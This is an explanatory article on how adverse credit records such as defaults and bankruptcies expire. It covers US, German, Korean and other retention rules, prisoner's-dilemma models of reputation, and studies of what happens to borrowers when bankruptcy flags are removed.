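# Expiry of adverse records and the effects of forgetting on cooperation

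## What is an adverse record, and why would anyone want it to expire?

An adverse record is a stored, shareable note that someone broke an obligation or harmed another party. Missed loan payments, bankruptcies and criminal convictions all leave one. Many laws hide such records after some years. The best-known apply to credit bureaus, which collect repayment records and supply them to lenders. Of the 113 countries with a credit bureau in January 2007, over 90 percent limited how long it could report a borrower's adverse records, according to Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*. People disagree about whether such limits do good.

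Suppose an employed, insured woman in her forties spends a month in hospital. She earns less for the rest of the year, receives bills her insurance does not cover, and stops paying her credit card. *The Economic Consequences of Hospital Admissions* (2016) found that among insured adults below retirement age, a hospital stay increases unpaid medical bills and bankruptcies, and that lost earnings are large compared with the extra medical spending. But hospital stays caused fewer than 5 percent of the bankruptcies in that sample, so a lender who sees a bankruptcy has no reason to assume that illness caused it.

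The card company now reports her to a credit bureau. She probably agreed to this when she took out the card, since the fine print generally includes permission to share her repayment history, as the St. Louis Fed's *Credit Bureaus* (2017) explains. If she later files for bankruptcy, the bureau gets that information from public records. Her file will also show late payments and any debts that a creditor sent to collectors, according to *What is a credit reporting company?*, a page from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

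Two years later she is well, back on full pay, and wants a car loan. The lender has never dealt with her, so it buys her credit report and finds a flag, the mark of a past default or bankruptcy. The CFPB's *What is a credit report?* notes that lenders use these reports to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Because of the flag, she pays more than her neighbour or gets no loan.

The card company gained nothing from warning a rival about her. It reports because it must do so to see other lenders' records. Jappelli and Pagano (2005), in *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*, point out that each lender would like to use the others' information without disclosing its own, and that bureaus therefore threaten to fine or expel members who supply late or inaccurate data. In some countries the central bank also runs a public register, and the law requires lenders to take part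 in it.

### Deterring and informing

The flag deters default, because borrowers who expect one try harder to avoid it, and it informs creditors, because people who defaulted once are more likely than others to default again. In *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device*, Padilla and Pagano describe how, once creditors tell one another about defaults, failing to pay one of them damages a borrower's standing with all of them. That threat can sustain a market with almost no other enforcement. Jappelli and Pagano cite the Brazilian market in postdated cheques, which was roughly as large as the country's total household credit and ran without collateral, guarantees or legal sanctions, but with a blacklist of people who wrote bad cheques.

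Sharing more information can weaken deterrence. Padilla and Pagano found that borrowers may try harder when lenders disclose only past defaults than when lenders share everything they know. A borrower whom every bank knows to be sound has little to fear from one default, because the banks will put it down to bad luck.

In the hospital case, the flag does neither job. The threat of a flag could not have made her pay money she did not have, and two years later the flag is a poor guide to what she will do next. The same flag does both jobs well when it is on the file of a man who ran up his card with no intention of paying, but the car lender cannot tell the two files apart.

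Time weakens the informing job in a way that one can write down. Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson (2022), in *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets*, treat a borrower's riskiness as a number θ that drifts from one period to the next:

θ′ = λθ + u

Here u is a random shock and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of today's riskiness carries over. If the process is stationary, the correlation between riskiness now and riskiness n periods later is λⁿ. After seven periods, the correlation is still 0.48 if λ is 0.9, but it is 0.008 if λ is 0.5, so a default that old is then nearly useless as a forecast. Blattner and colleagues estimate that US borrowers' riskiness is persistent, which counts against very early deletion there.

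Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, make the same point about convictions without the algebra: people change while their records stay the same, and an accurate record can stop supporting the conclusions that people once reasonably drew from it. Deterrence, however, depends on what a borrower expects before she defaults, so a record that no longer helps predict one borrower's behavior may still deter others. If it does, deleting it weakens that deterrence, an effect that can't be detected by examining only the borrower whose record was deleted.

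### Forgiving and forgetting

Forgiving a debt cancels it, whereas forgetting removes the adverse record of the default. People tend to treat the two as the same thing in ordinary speech, and Elul and Gottardi complain that economists who study the "fresh start" in bankruptcy typically look only at the cancelled debts. Someone who goes bankrupt in the US can have her debts cancelled and still have the bankruptcy on her credit record for up to ten years.

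South Korea introduced forgetting and forgiveness separately, a day apart, in the autumn of 2025. On September 30 lenders began to erase the overdue-debt history of people who had repaid in full. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Credit Recovery Support Available from Today for Up to 3.7 Million Individuals* (2025), the scheme covered overdue debts of up to 50 million won from January 2020 to August 2025, if the debtor repaid them by the end of December. It erased records but did not cancel any debt. On October 1 the commission launched a fund that buys long-overdue debts and, after checking what the debtor can afford, either forgives them or restructures them. The commission's *A New Long-term Debt Restructuring Program Launched to Assist Vulnerable Groups* (2025) put the eligible debts at about 16.4 trillion won, owed by some 1.13 million people.

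Moral philosophers use "forgive" in yet another sense. Fenwick and colleagues, drawing on Hegel and Hannah Arendt, take it to mean no longer treating the deed as the whole truth about the person. On this view, an institution can forgive someone and still keep the record. They therefore propose limits on how much weight decision-makers give to older records, as well as time limits on particular uses.

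### Four ways a record can lose force

Under the simplest rule, an adverse record expires, or drops out of view, on a fixed date. The law sets a retention period, which is how long a bureau may keep or show the record, and the record expires when that period ends. The borrower knows the date in advance and doesn't have to do anything to earn the removal.

A second possibility is that the record counts for less each period instead of vanishing at a set date. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a rating service of this type, called Cairn, in which AI agents score the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Scores run from 0 to 1, a newcomer starts at 0.5, and the weight of every rating halves every three days. One rating of the lowest possible value lowers a newcomer's score to 0.458. If no further ratings arrive, the formula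 gives a score of about 0.486 after three days and 0.499 after nine. The rating stays in a permanent log that other agents can search.

Expiry can also depend on a condition, most often repayment. The Belgian public register that Jappelli and Pagano describe combined repayment with time limits. It deleted arrears one year after the borrower paid them and defaults two years after, while a debtor who never paid had to wait for the general limit of ten years. This gives a defaulter a reason to pay late rather than never, which a fixed expiry date alone does not. It helps less when someone has changed her ways but still lacks the money to repay.

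An amnesty is a one-off deletion of many people's records at once. The Korean erasure was an amnesty conditional on repayment, and by the end of 2025 it had reached about 2.93 million people, who would otherwise have faced restrictions for up to five years after repaying. The Asia Business Daily's *End of Credit Recovery Support Measures* reports that 123,000 individuals and 228,000 sole proprietors paid off their debts after the announcement, which the regulator took as a sign that the offer encouraged repayment. Some of them would have paid anyway, but we can't tell how many without a comparison group. Korea had also run similar schemes in 2021 and 2024, so its amnesties are only loosely one-off, and a debtor who has seen three in five years may reasonably wait for the next.

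### The game underneath

Most of the theory about records and cooperation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation to cheat a cooperator, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff. With 5, 3, 1 and 0 for these, and the row player's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

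| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more points than cooperating, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A borrower faces a similar temptation to take the money and not repay, although a loan differs from this game because the lender moves first.

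Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can respond tomorrow to a defection today. Players' own memories are enough if the same two people keep meeting, but if partners change, each new partner has to learn about earlier defections from someone else. An adverse record passes on that information.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. At 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. In the table, a defector gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 in every later round in which others punish him, so the threat of punishment deters him only if there are enough of those rounds and he cares enough about them.

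Real records contain mistakes. Noise means errors that make a cooperative party look like a defector, as when a bank loses a payment and reports it as missed.

Three more terms come from the economics of lending and insurance. Moral hazard is the temptation to behave worse when the penalty is smaller. The American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015) explains that this is a problem for lenders because they cannot distinguish a borrower who failed through bad luck from one who hardly tried. Adverse selection is the harm done to a market when one side cannot tell good partners from bad. If a lender charges everybody the same rate, for instance, the safest borrowers may leave and the risky ones stay. Pooling means treating different parties alike because the information that separates them is hidden. Expiry pools borrowers on purpose. Once the flag comes off, the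 woman from the hospital and the man who never meant to pay both look like people who never defaulted.

### What changes when records expire

Most of the arguments for and against expiry came up when the US Congress debated the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1969 and 1970. According to Elul and Gottardi, supporters of deletion argued that without it a stigmatised person could never get a fresh start, that old information might be less reliable, and that computers had limited storage. Opponents replied that deletion would discourage repayment, hide seriously bad risks, lead lenders to tighten credit, and make honest borrowers subsidise dishonest ones. The storage argument no longer applies because storage is now cheap, but people still make all the others.

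Three effects remain. One is weaker deterrence. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) isolates this effect in a model where each player has only two encounters, with different partners, and a player who exploits a cooperator in the first carries a mark into the second. If the mark might disappear between encounters, exploiting the first partner becomes more attractive. If it always disappears, every self-interested player defects in the first encounter. The result is clear-cut partly because honest players in this model stay honest for life and self-interested ones stay self-interested, so no one can reform.

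The second effect of expiry is that it gives a second chance to people who have reformed, or who were only ever unlucky. A permanent blacklist removes their reason to try. Jappelli and Pagano observe that a defaulter who finds the money may not bother to repay if his name is ruined regardless, and that the prospect of a lifelong mark may deter even fairly solid borrowers from taking a loan. Once his file is clean, a former defaulter again has a reputation to lose. But expiry also clears the records of people who have not changed, and how many of each group it clears has to be measured.

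The third effect is release from grudges. Suppose two players in the table share one record, and both stop cooperating for good as soon as it shows a defection. A single false entry then permanently reduces each player's payoff from 3 points a round to 1. If entries expire after five rounds, the same mistake lowers their payoffs for five rounds, and then they start again. But the punishing moves are themselves defections. If they go into the record as new offences, it always contains a recent defection and the punishment never ends. Li and Lukyanov avoid this by marking only players who defect against a cooperator.

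The question now arises for AI agents too, because their logs persist unless someone makes them expire. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) contrasts human memory, which forgets and reinterprets, with AI memory, which tends to preserve things literally. Some designers want records to be permanent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a protocol for registries in which agents collect feedback from their clients, lets a client revoke a rating, but the pointers and hashes stored on the blockchain cannot be deleted.

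## How long may a default or bankruptcy stay on a credit file?

An American credit bureau may show a bankruptcy for ten years and most other adverse records for seven. A German bureau usually deletes a default three years after the debtor pays, and the record of a discharge from insolvency after six months. Congress set the American periods by statute, while the German three-year period comes from the bureaus' own code. In April 2025, two German appeal courts, ruling a day apart, disagreed about whether bureaus may keep records of paid debts that long.

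### The American statute

Section 605 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars credit bureaus from reporting any bankruptcy case more than ten years old. Congress set that limit at fourteen years in 1970 and cut it to ten in 1978. The limit is seven years for accounts that a lender has written off or sent to collectors, and for nearly every other adverse item. Civil judgments and arrests can stay for seven years or until the statute of limitations runs out, whichever is longer.

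Federal law sets no limit on how long a bureau may report a criminal conviction. The limit used to be seven years from the end of the case or from release or parole, but Congress removed it in 1998. A bureau may therefore report a forty-year-old conviction but not an eight-year-old credit card default.

How long a record stays on file also depends on when the period starts. A bankruptcy's ten years run from a court order that comes at or soon after filing. A paid tax lien's seven years run from payment, so a lien that is paid after five years can stay on file for twelve. For an account that goes to collectors, the seven years start 180 days after the beginning of the delinquency that led to the collection. Suppose the woman whose hospital stay led her to default missed her card payment on March 1, 2020 and never caught up. Her seven years started on August 28, 2020, and the bureau has to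 drop the account by August 28, 2027. That deadline stays the same if the bank sells her debt to a collector in 2023 or if she pays it. Congress added the 180-day rule in 1996. Without a fixed start, a creditor could keep a debt on file longer by waiting to send it to collectors.

These limits do not apply to reports requested for a loan of $150,000 or more, life insurance of that amount, or a job that pays $75,000 or more. The exceptions presumably exist because a hidden bad risk costs the lender or employer more when the sum is larger. But mortgages and well-paid jobs are a large part of what a fresh start is for. Congress last raised the thresholds in 1996, from $50,000 for loans and insurance and $20,000 for jobs, so inflation brings more ordinary mortgages and salaries into the exceptions every year.

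### Chapter 13, and what lenders remember for themselves

American consumers have two main ways to go bankrupt (Musto 2004, *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*). Under Chapter 7 the debtor gives up any assets above an exempt amount and the court cancels most of her debts. Under Chapter 13 she keeps her assets and follows a plan to repay part of what she owes over three to five years. If she completes the plan, the court cancels the rest. About 70 percent of personal filings at the time were under Chapter 7.

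Section 605 allows both Chapter 7 and Chapter 13 bankruptcies to stay on file for up to ten years. The big American bureaus choose to remove Chapter 13 records seven years after filing. The usual explanation is that the shorter period rewards people who repay some of their debt. It also makes up for some of the time that Chapter 13 takes. A debtor who finishes a five-year plan carries the record for two more years under the bureaus' policy, rather than the five more that the statute allows. A Chapter 7 debtor usually gets her discharge within months, so she carries the record for more than nine years afterwards.

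For the last three of those years, the Chapter 7 flag is more or less alone on the report. Musto points out that the late payments and write-offs from before the filing are all gone by the seventh year. A lender who reads the report in year eight can see that the applicant went bankrupt, but not how much she owed or how long she struggled to pay.

The statute restricts what bureaus report to others but does not stop lenders from using what they already know. In Musto's example, a card issuer that lost money in a bankruptcy twelve years ago and noted it in its own files can apparently still refuse that customer because of it. He adds that this may encourage card issuers to merge, since a merged company can draw on more records of its own, although a court might decide that the statute covers records acquired this way. Expiry therefore hides more from a small lender than from a large one that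 has already dealt with much of the population, and it helps a borrower most with lenders she has never defaulted on.

### Medical debt

Section 605 treats medical debt separately only when the patient is a veteran. Under a 2018 amendment, the nationwide bureaus must leave out a veteran's medical debt for the first year after the treatment, and must remove an overdue one once the veteran has paid or settled it. Both duties apply only if the bureau actually knows that the debt is a veteran's. The same law set up a government database where bureaus can check this.

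Other patients rely mostly on the bureaus' own policy. In 2022 and 2023 Equifax, Experian and TransUnion stopped showing medical debts that were paid, less than a year old, or under $500. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule that would have kept all medical debts out of the reports lenders use, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that July, before it took effect. Some states, including New York and Colorado, have their own bans, though the CFPB argued in October 2025 that federal law overrides them. Where no state ban applies, an unpaid hospital bill of more than $500 can still go on the patient's file after a year.

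These rules depend on who the creditor is, not on why the patient fell behind. If the woman from the hospital owes both a hospital bill and a card balance and pays them a year later, the hospital bill disappears from her file, but the card default stays until its seven years are up. Since lost earnings account for much of the financial damage from a hospital stay, rules about medical bills don't cover much of the damage illness does to a credit file.

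### The public register and the private copy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. It has no list like the one in section 605, so organisations must work out how long that is. Germany's credit bureaus did so in a code of conduct, the current version of which is *Verhaltensregeln für die Prüf- und Speicherfristen von personenbezogenen Daten* (2024). Their trade association, Die Wirtschaftsauskunfteien e.V., drew it up, and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse approved it. Bureaus sign up to the code voluntarily. The association's members include SCHUFA, a private company that rates people's creditworthiness for banks, energy suppliers and phone companies.

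The first dispute was about insolvency records. When a German court discharges someone's remaining debts, the public insolvency register shows the discharge for six months. SCHUFA copied these entries and, under an earlier version of the code, kept them for three years. Some of the people affected asked the data protection commissioner to intervene. When the commissioner refused, they went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's highest court.

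That court ruled on December 7, 2023 that a private bureau may not keep the information for longer than the public register does. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the reasons. A discharge is meant to let people back into economic life, but lenders still count it against them. The German legislature had decided that six months of publicity was enough, so after that the debtor's interests outweigh the public's interest in the information, and the bureau has to delete its copy. If the bureau could keep its copy for two and a half years longer than the public register, the six-month limit would do little to help debtors. The judges left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold its own copy during the six months.

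### The Cologne ruling and its reversal

The next case concerned records of debts that had been paid. According to heise's *Credit data storage*, an unnamed plaintiff failed to pay three debts on time between 2019 and 2021 and settled them up to 21 months late. SCHUFA kept the records after the payments and told inquiring companies that the risk of default was "very critical". The plaintiff sued for damages, lost in Bonn, and won 500 euros on appeal in Cologne on April 10, 2025.

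The Cologne judges extended the 2023 ruling by analogy. Germany has a second public list, the debtor register, of people whose debts creditors have tried and failed to enforce. An entry is deleted once the debtor proves that she has paid. The judges reasoned that this deletion would be pointless if a credit bureau could go on showing the paid debt for three more years. They concluded that SCHUFA should have erased the records as soon as the debts were paid.

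A day later, OLG München's *Zulässigkeit der dreijährigen Speicherung von Daten über erledigte Zahlungsstörungen* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, holding that a bureau could keep a settled default for three years, at least where the debtor had owed several thousand euros for several years. Judges in Nuremberg agreed with the Munich court, but because of the Cologne ruling they felt unable to dismiss similar appeals without a hearing. They heard eight such cases in one session on December 9, 2025.

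The Federal Court of Justice overturned the Cologne ruling on December 18, 2025, in case I ZR 97/25, because SCHUFA had received these records directly from the creditors, not from the public register. The 2023 ruling was meant to stop bureaus from keeping a copy of a public record after the original is deleted, and these records had no public original. The court added that a bureau may apply standard retention periods as long as it takes account of individual cases, and that the periods in the approved code generally strike a fair balance.

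Whether this is persuasive depends on why the debtor register deletes paid debts. If the legislature meant that nobody should hold a debt against someone who has paid it, then the Cologne judges were right, and it makes no difference how the bureau learned of the debt. If the register deletes paid debts only because it exists to warn about people who have not paid, its deletion rule doesn't show what a bureau should do. The federal judges' test is practical because a bureau can easily tell where an entry came from. But it is arbitrary to the debtor, since a lender sees the same adverse entry however SCHUFA obtained it.

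The two sides also disagreed about whether the old information is useful. In August 2025, OLG München (2025) found that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of a new one three years after settlement. SCHUFA, which has an interest in the answer, told the German government that people who settled a default in the past three years are ten times as likely to default again as people with no default. SCHUFA says outsiders have validated this figure, but it combines people who settled last month with people who settled almost three years ago. It shows that settled defaults are informative, but a legislature choosing between one year and three would need the risk for each year after settlement.

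### Three years, eighteen months, or special circumstances

Under the code that the federal judges approved, a bureau keeps a paid debt on file for three years. It must delete the record after 18 months if the debtor paid within 100 days of the creditor's report, the bureau has received no other adverse report about her, and she does not appear in the debtor register or the insolvency notices. The shorter period is for people who overlooked a bill. Both periods run from payment, so the record is deleted about 21 months after the report if she pays on day 99, but almost 40 months after it if she pays on day 101.

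The federal judges also required bureaus to consider special circumstances that might justify an even shorter period. The debtor must show that her interest in deletion is far above average. Two appeal courts have since applied this test, both strictly. In OLG Nürnberg's *Speicherfristen für erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei Wirtschaftsauskunfteien* (2025), a man complained that the record marked him as unreliable and that he had trouble opening a bank account, renting a flat and changing his energy supplier. The judges replied that everyone with such a record has these problems, so they cannot count as special. OLG München's *Speicherfrist für Zahlungsstörungen* (2026) took the same view of a man who said he had been turned down for leases and for loans to buy a house and a car. He had also paid one of his debts 235 days after it reached SCHUFA in August 2021, which was too late for the 18-month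 rule to apply.

On this reading, a debtor cannot get an early deletion by proving that the entry harms her. She needs an unusual reason for having defaulted. OLG Nürnberg's possible example was a person with sound finances who could not pay because someone else had unexpectedly failed to pay him, and who quickly caught up. The woman from the hospital could argue that her illness was a similar reason, provided that she caught up quickly, but most people could not use this route.

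The original case went back to Cologne, where the judges must decide whether the plaintiff has shown any special circumstances. They do not appear to have published a second ruling yet. SCHUFA has also sought more certainty through legislation. In May 2025, six weeks after it lost in Cologne, it asked ministries and members of parliament to write the periods for settled defaults into the Federal Data Protection Act. Its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *BDSG-Novelle* (2025), still listed the proposal in June 2026, half a year after SCHUFA won its appeal.

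### When the clock starts and whether paying stops it

Retention periods differ a good deal between countries. The table gives the standard periods for Britain under industry practice, for Sweden under the Credit Information Act, and for France under the central bank's register of repayment problems.

| Country | Period for an ordinary default | When the clock starts | What repayment does |
|---|---|---|---|
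| United States | 7 years | 180 days after the delinquency begins | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | 6 years | Date of default | Nothing |
| Sweden | 3 years | Date of the recorded event | Nothing |
| France | At most 5 years | Date of registration | Removes the entry, if the debtor pays in full |
| Germany | 3 years | Latest report if unpaid, payment date if paid | Restarts the clock, with 18 months for quick payers |

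If the clock starts at the default, everyone can work out when the record will expire, and the creditor cannot delay it. The weakness, as with any fixed expiry date, is that paying does not clear the file sooner. Two Americans who default on the same day get clean files on the same day, even if one pays in the second year and the other never pays. Debtors still have some reason to pay, because lenders may treat a default more kindly while it is visible if it is marked as paid, and the creditor can sue.

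France is the most lenient toward debtors who repay. It removes their names from the register as soon as they pay in full, which is roughly what the Cologne judges wanted for Germany. This gives debtors a strong reason to pay, but it also means lenders can't see who paid very late. If the Munich judges are right about the risk, those people are riskier borrowers than they appear. English law compromises on court judgments, removing them from the public register if the debtor pays within a month and otherwise keeping them there for six years.

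Under the German code, paying a debt can even keep it on file longer. For an unpaid debt, the three years start with the creditor's first report and restart each time the creditor sends an update. Suppose a creditor reports a debt once and never updates it. The record expires after three years if the debtor never pays, but if she pays at the end of the second year, the three years restart and the record lasts until the end of the fifth. A creditor can prevent this result by sending regular updates, which can keep a non-payer on file indefinitely.

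In Germany, a debtor who pays in full but late waits longer after payment for the record to be deleted than an insolvent debtor waits after discharge. The bureau must delete a discharge after six months, along with every debt that the proceedings recognisably covered. A debt paid late stays on file for 18 months or three years after payment. However, insolvency proceedings generally last about three years, and the bureau may show them for as long as the public register does, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

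### Copies that outlive the record

The European judgment of 2023 established that a credit bureau must delete its copy of a public entry when the original expires. This rule helps debtors less when the same default has reached the bureau twice. If a creditor reports an unpaid bill to SCHUFA and later also gets the debtor onto the public register, payment removes the register entry and SCHUFA's copy of it. But the creditor's own report can stay for three years because it is not a copy of the register entry.

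A bureau might keep a record even after the retention period ends. In July 2026, journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA keeps expired entries in a separate database. *Datenschützer mahnen Schufa ab* (Reuter, 2026) reports that these entries include old loans, seizures of wages or property, personal insolvencies, and debts paid off years ago, and that millions of people are affected. SCHUFA left these entries out when people asked for a copy of their data.

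Ernicke explains in *Schufa* that SCHUFA uses old entries to test its new credit score. It calculates the score a person would have had on a past date and checks whether that score would have predicted the trouble that followed. The company argues that its clients have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the score works, and that the old entries don't affect anyone's current score. Critics doubt that SCHUFA is allowed to keep the entries in a form that identifies people, and they worry that a client could learn about a customer's past difficulties from the tests. The Hessian data protection commissioner opened an examination. The privacy organisation noyb demanded that SCHUFA stop, and when the company refused, noyb announced on September 10, 2026 that it would go to court.

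Each side can cite the code. It defines the retention period as the time after which a bureau may no longer use the data in its ordinary business, especially for scoring and for reports to others. After that, the bureau may still hold the data for internal purposes, and Die Wirtschaftsauskunfteien e.V. lists billing, backups, data protection checks and legal defence as examples. Testing a score is not on the list, though the list is not exhaustive. But a test that clients can use to evaluate the score is harder to call internal than a backup.

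Basing retention periods on evidence is difficult because testing whether a four-year-old default still predicts anything requires knowing who defaulted four years ago and how they have behaved since. If every bureau destroyed its records after three years, none could check whether three years was too long or too short. Researchers could do most of that work with files without names, as long as someone had linked the old entries to the later ones before removing the names.

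## What happens to borrowers when the record comes off on schedule?

Much of what economists know about expiry comes from American credit files that cover the same people before and after a bureau removes their bankruptcy flag. After the removal, their credit scores rise and card companies lend them more, but their jobs and earnings hardly change. Economists disagree about whether the extra credit leads them back into financial trouble.

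A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, with higher scores for safer borrowers. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Do Credit Markets Watch the Waving Flag of Bankruptcy?* (2017), Americans' scores fall by almost 100 points over the four years before they file for bankruptcy and partly recover afterwards. Comparing people with and without a bankruptcy flag on their credit record therefore reveals little about the flag's effect, because people with one have often also lost a job, fallen ill or missed many payments.

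A bankruptcy flag comes off a borrower's credit record seven or ten years after she filed, regardless of her finances at the time. So if her score jumps that month and her card limit rises soon after, the flag's removal is the most likely cause.

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, though, because people tend to recover gradually after bankruptcy and their other adverse records expire too. A good study therefore needs a comparison group of people who went bankrupt equally long ago but whose records still show it.

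### Market efficiency in reverse

Musto used two sets of files from the credit bureau Experian. One covers 44,353 people who had a Chapter 7 flag in July 1994 and 20,000 who had none, with a report every three months until April 1996 and a last one in September 1997. The other follows about 100,000 people month by month from March 1997 to March 2000. It includes far fewer bankrupts but shows the exact month each flag disappeared.

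He looked mainly at credit cards, because card companies search credit reports for new customers and at the time mailed about 3 billion offers a year. A better report soon leads to more card credit, but it affects car borrowing only when someone shops for a car.

Musto measured how far each former bankrupt's credit score moved over one year, expressed as a rank among people without a bankruptcy flag. Some of the former bankrupts were in their third year after discharge, some in their sixth, and some in their tenth, when the flag comes off. Comparing the tenth year with the others separates the effect of removing the flag from the effect of time passing. The table gives the extra change in rank, in percentile points, in the seventh year, when old late payments and write-offs disappear, and in the tenth.

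| Rank at the start of the year | Extra change in year 7 | Extra change in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | +1.4 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| 10–20 | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| 20–30 | +3.7 | +3.2 |
| 30–40 | +2.0 | +10.0 |
| 40–50 | −0.7 (not significant) | +19.3 |

In the highest score band, losing the bankruptcy flag moved the average person ahead of 19 percent of the population without a flag. In the lowest band it made no detectable difference, presumably because the rest of those people's records was already bad enough. The removal of late payments and write-offs in the seventh year mostly helped people with low scores, who had the worst ones on file.

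Card companies responded to the new scores by extending more credit to some filers. Those ranked between the 33rd and 50th percentiles gained about $1,800 in card limits in the tenth year, on top of the usual growth. Filers between the 17th and 33rd gained about $1,070 in the tenth year and $1,630 in the eleventh, and those below the 17th gained little or nothing. In the monthly files, the new cards began to appear about six months after the removal. Card companies evidently relied on the bureaus to learn about old bankruptcies, since credit should not have increased if they had another source.

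The higher scores did not last. Musto compared 2,888 people who had lost their flags by April 1996 with the 20,000 who had no flag to lose. He judged each person's later results against their July 1994 score, which still took any bankruptcy into account. In April 1996 the former bankrupts' scores were 6 points higher than expected, but by September 1997 they were 8 points lower than expected. They owed about $5,000 more than expected at the first date and about $8,200 more at the second, roughly a quarter of it on cards. By the second date they were also more likely than expected to be at least 30 days late on a debt.

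Musto calls this "market efficiency in reverse". When lenders learn something true about a borrower, the price and amount of her credit should move closer to what her risk justifies. Here lenders lose a true fact, so they give credit to people they would otherwise have refused, and some of those people then fall behind on payments. The increase in credit is hard to dispute. The link to later delinquency is less certain, because Musto compares former bankrupts in those years with people who have no bankruptcy on file. His test works only if a former bankrupt and another person with the same score were equally risky to begin with. The score forecasts the next 24 months, but the extra delinquency appeared after 38 months and not after 21.

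The monthly files are inconclusive because only 96 people in them lost a flag early enough for Musto to follow them for two years. Their scores were about 10 points lower than expected after 18 months, but after 24 months the gap had shrunk to 6 points and was within the margin of error. Musto also found that former bankrupts fell behind on payments more often in states that let debtors keep more of their property, as one would expect if some people consider their legal protections when they borrow. This evidence is weak because the 96 people were spread over two kinds of state.

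### Seven-year flags against ten-year flags

*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) compares people who filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 13 with people who filed under Chapter 7. Chapter 13 flags are removed seven years after filing, three years earlier than Chapter 7 flags. The two groups' credit scores rise in parallel until the seventh anniversary, so a gap that opens at that point probably comes from the removal of the Chapter 13 flags. Old late payments don't explain the gap, because both groups lose them from their records at about the same time.

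The data consist of Equifax credit files for roughly 300,000 people and tax records for about 3.5 million, all of whom had filed for bankruptcy between 1995 and 2004 and received a discharge.

| Outcome | Average before removal | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | +9 in the first year, +2 in the third |
| Total card limit | $2,784 | +$1,328 after three years |
| Total card balance | $1,819 | +$781 after three years |
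| Has a mortgage | 41.0% | +2.0 percentage points in the first year |
| Has a wage job | 87.5% | −0.2 percentage points after three years (not significant) |

The jump in the score corresponds to a fall of about 3 percentage points, from 32 percent, in the predicted chance of a serious delinquency. After this modest change, card limits rose by almost half. The mortgage effect came entirely from people whose flags disappeared between 2008 and 2011. Before the financial crisis, subprime lenders gave mortgages to people with bad records anyway, so losing the flag made no immediate difference. Expiry seems to help most when lenders are strict.

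Dobbie and colleagues did not find the later decline that Musto found. The score advantage shrank each year but was still positive after three years. They add that Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang (2018), who studied card borrowing after flag removal, found no later deterioration either. Dobbie and colleagues' test is better than Musto's, since it compares bankrupts with other bankrupts. But everyone in it who lost a flag had completed a Chapter 13 repayment plan. In the sample Liberty Street Economics describes, only 56 percent of Chapter 13 filers did so, and the rest kept their flags for ten years. People who have stuck to a repayment plan for three to five years may well handle new credit better than the Chapter 7 filers Musto followed, in which case both findings could be right.

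The woman who defaulted on her card after a hospital stay might never go bankrupt. Her file would then show a charge-off, a debt the lender has written off. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, studied both kinds of record in TransUnion files for 246,000 people. Credit scores rose by 15 points in the year after a charge-off was removed and by 14 after a bankruptcy was. People whose charge-offs were removed then had card limits and balances about 20 percent higher, but the economists detected no jump in car loans or mortgages. They could compare these people only with others whose records had yet to come off. Since everyone's record comes off after the same number of years, this method can't fully separate the effect of removal from the effect of time passing, and its estimates for later years are less reliable than those for the first.

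### More credit but no better jobs

Dobbie and colleagues found no rise in employment when the flag came off, although many American employers look at applicants' credit reports and campaigners have long argued that a bad report keeps people out of work. The tax records they used cover enough people to rule out an increase of more than about 0.4 percentage points after three years. They also split the sample into 384 groups by sex, race, age and state. After they allowed for the number of tests, only one group showed a significant effect (non-white women aged 40 or over in Rhode Island), which is weak evidence of a real difference.

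Employment could have stayed the same because two effects cancelled out. Employers might want to hire more people once their files are clean, while those people feel less need to work because they can now borrow. In that case wages should have risen, because employers would be competing for fewer willing workers, but wages did not rise. Dobbie and colleagues also looked at American states that had banned employers from checking credit reports. A ban hides the flag from employers but not from lenders, so it should raise employment if employers had been turning people away because of the flag. They again found no clear effect, although most of these bans took effect around the financial crisis, which makes it hard to say what employment would have been without them.

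To find out why lenders react to the flag and employers do not, the researchers studied what they call hidden flags, which the bureau has just removed, so the researchers know about them but a new lender or employer does not. They matched people who had a hidden Chapter 13 flag with people who had never gone bankrupt. If the two groups behave alike afterwards, the flag contained no useful information.

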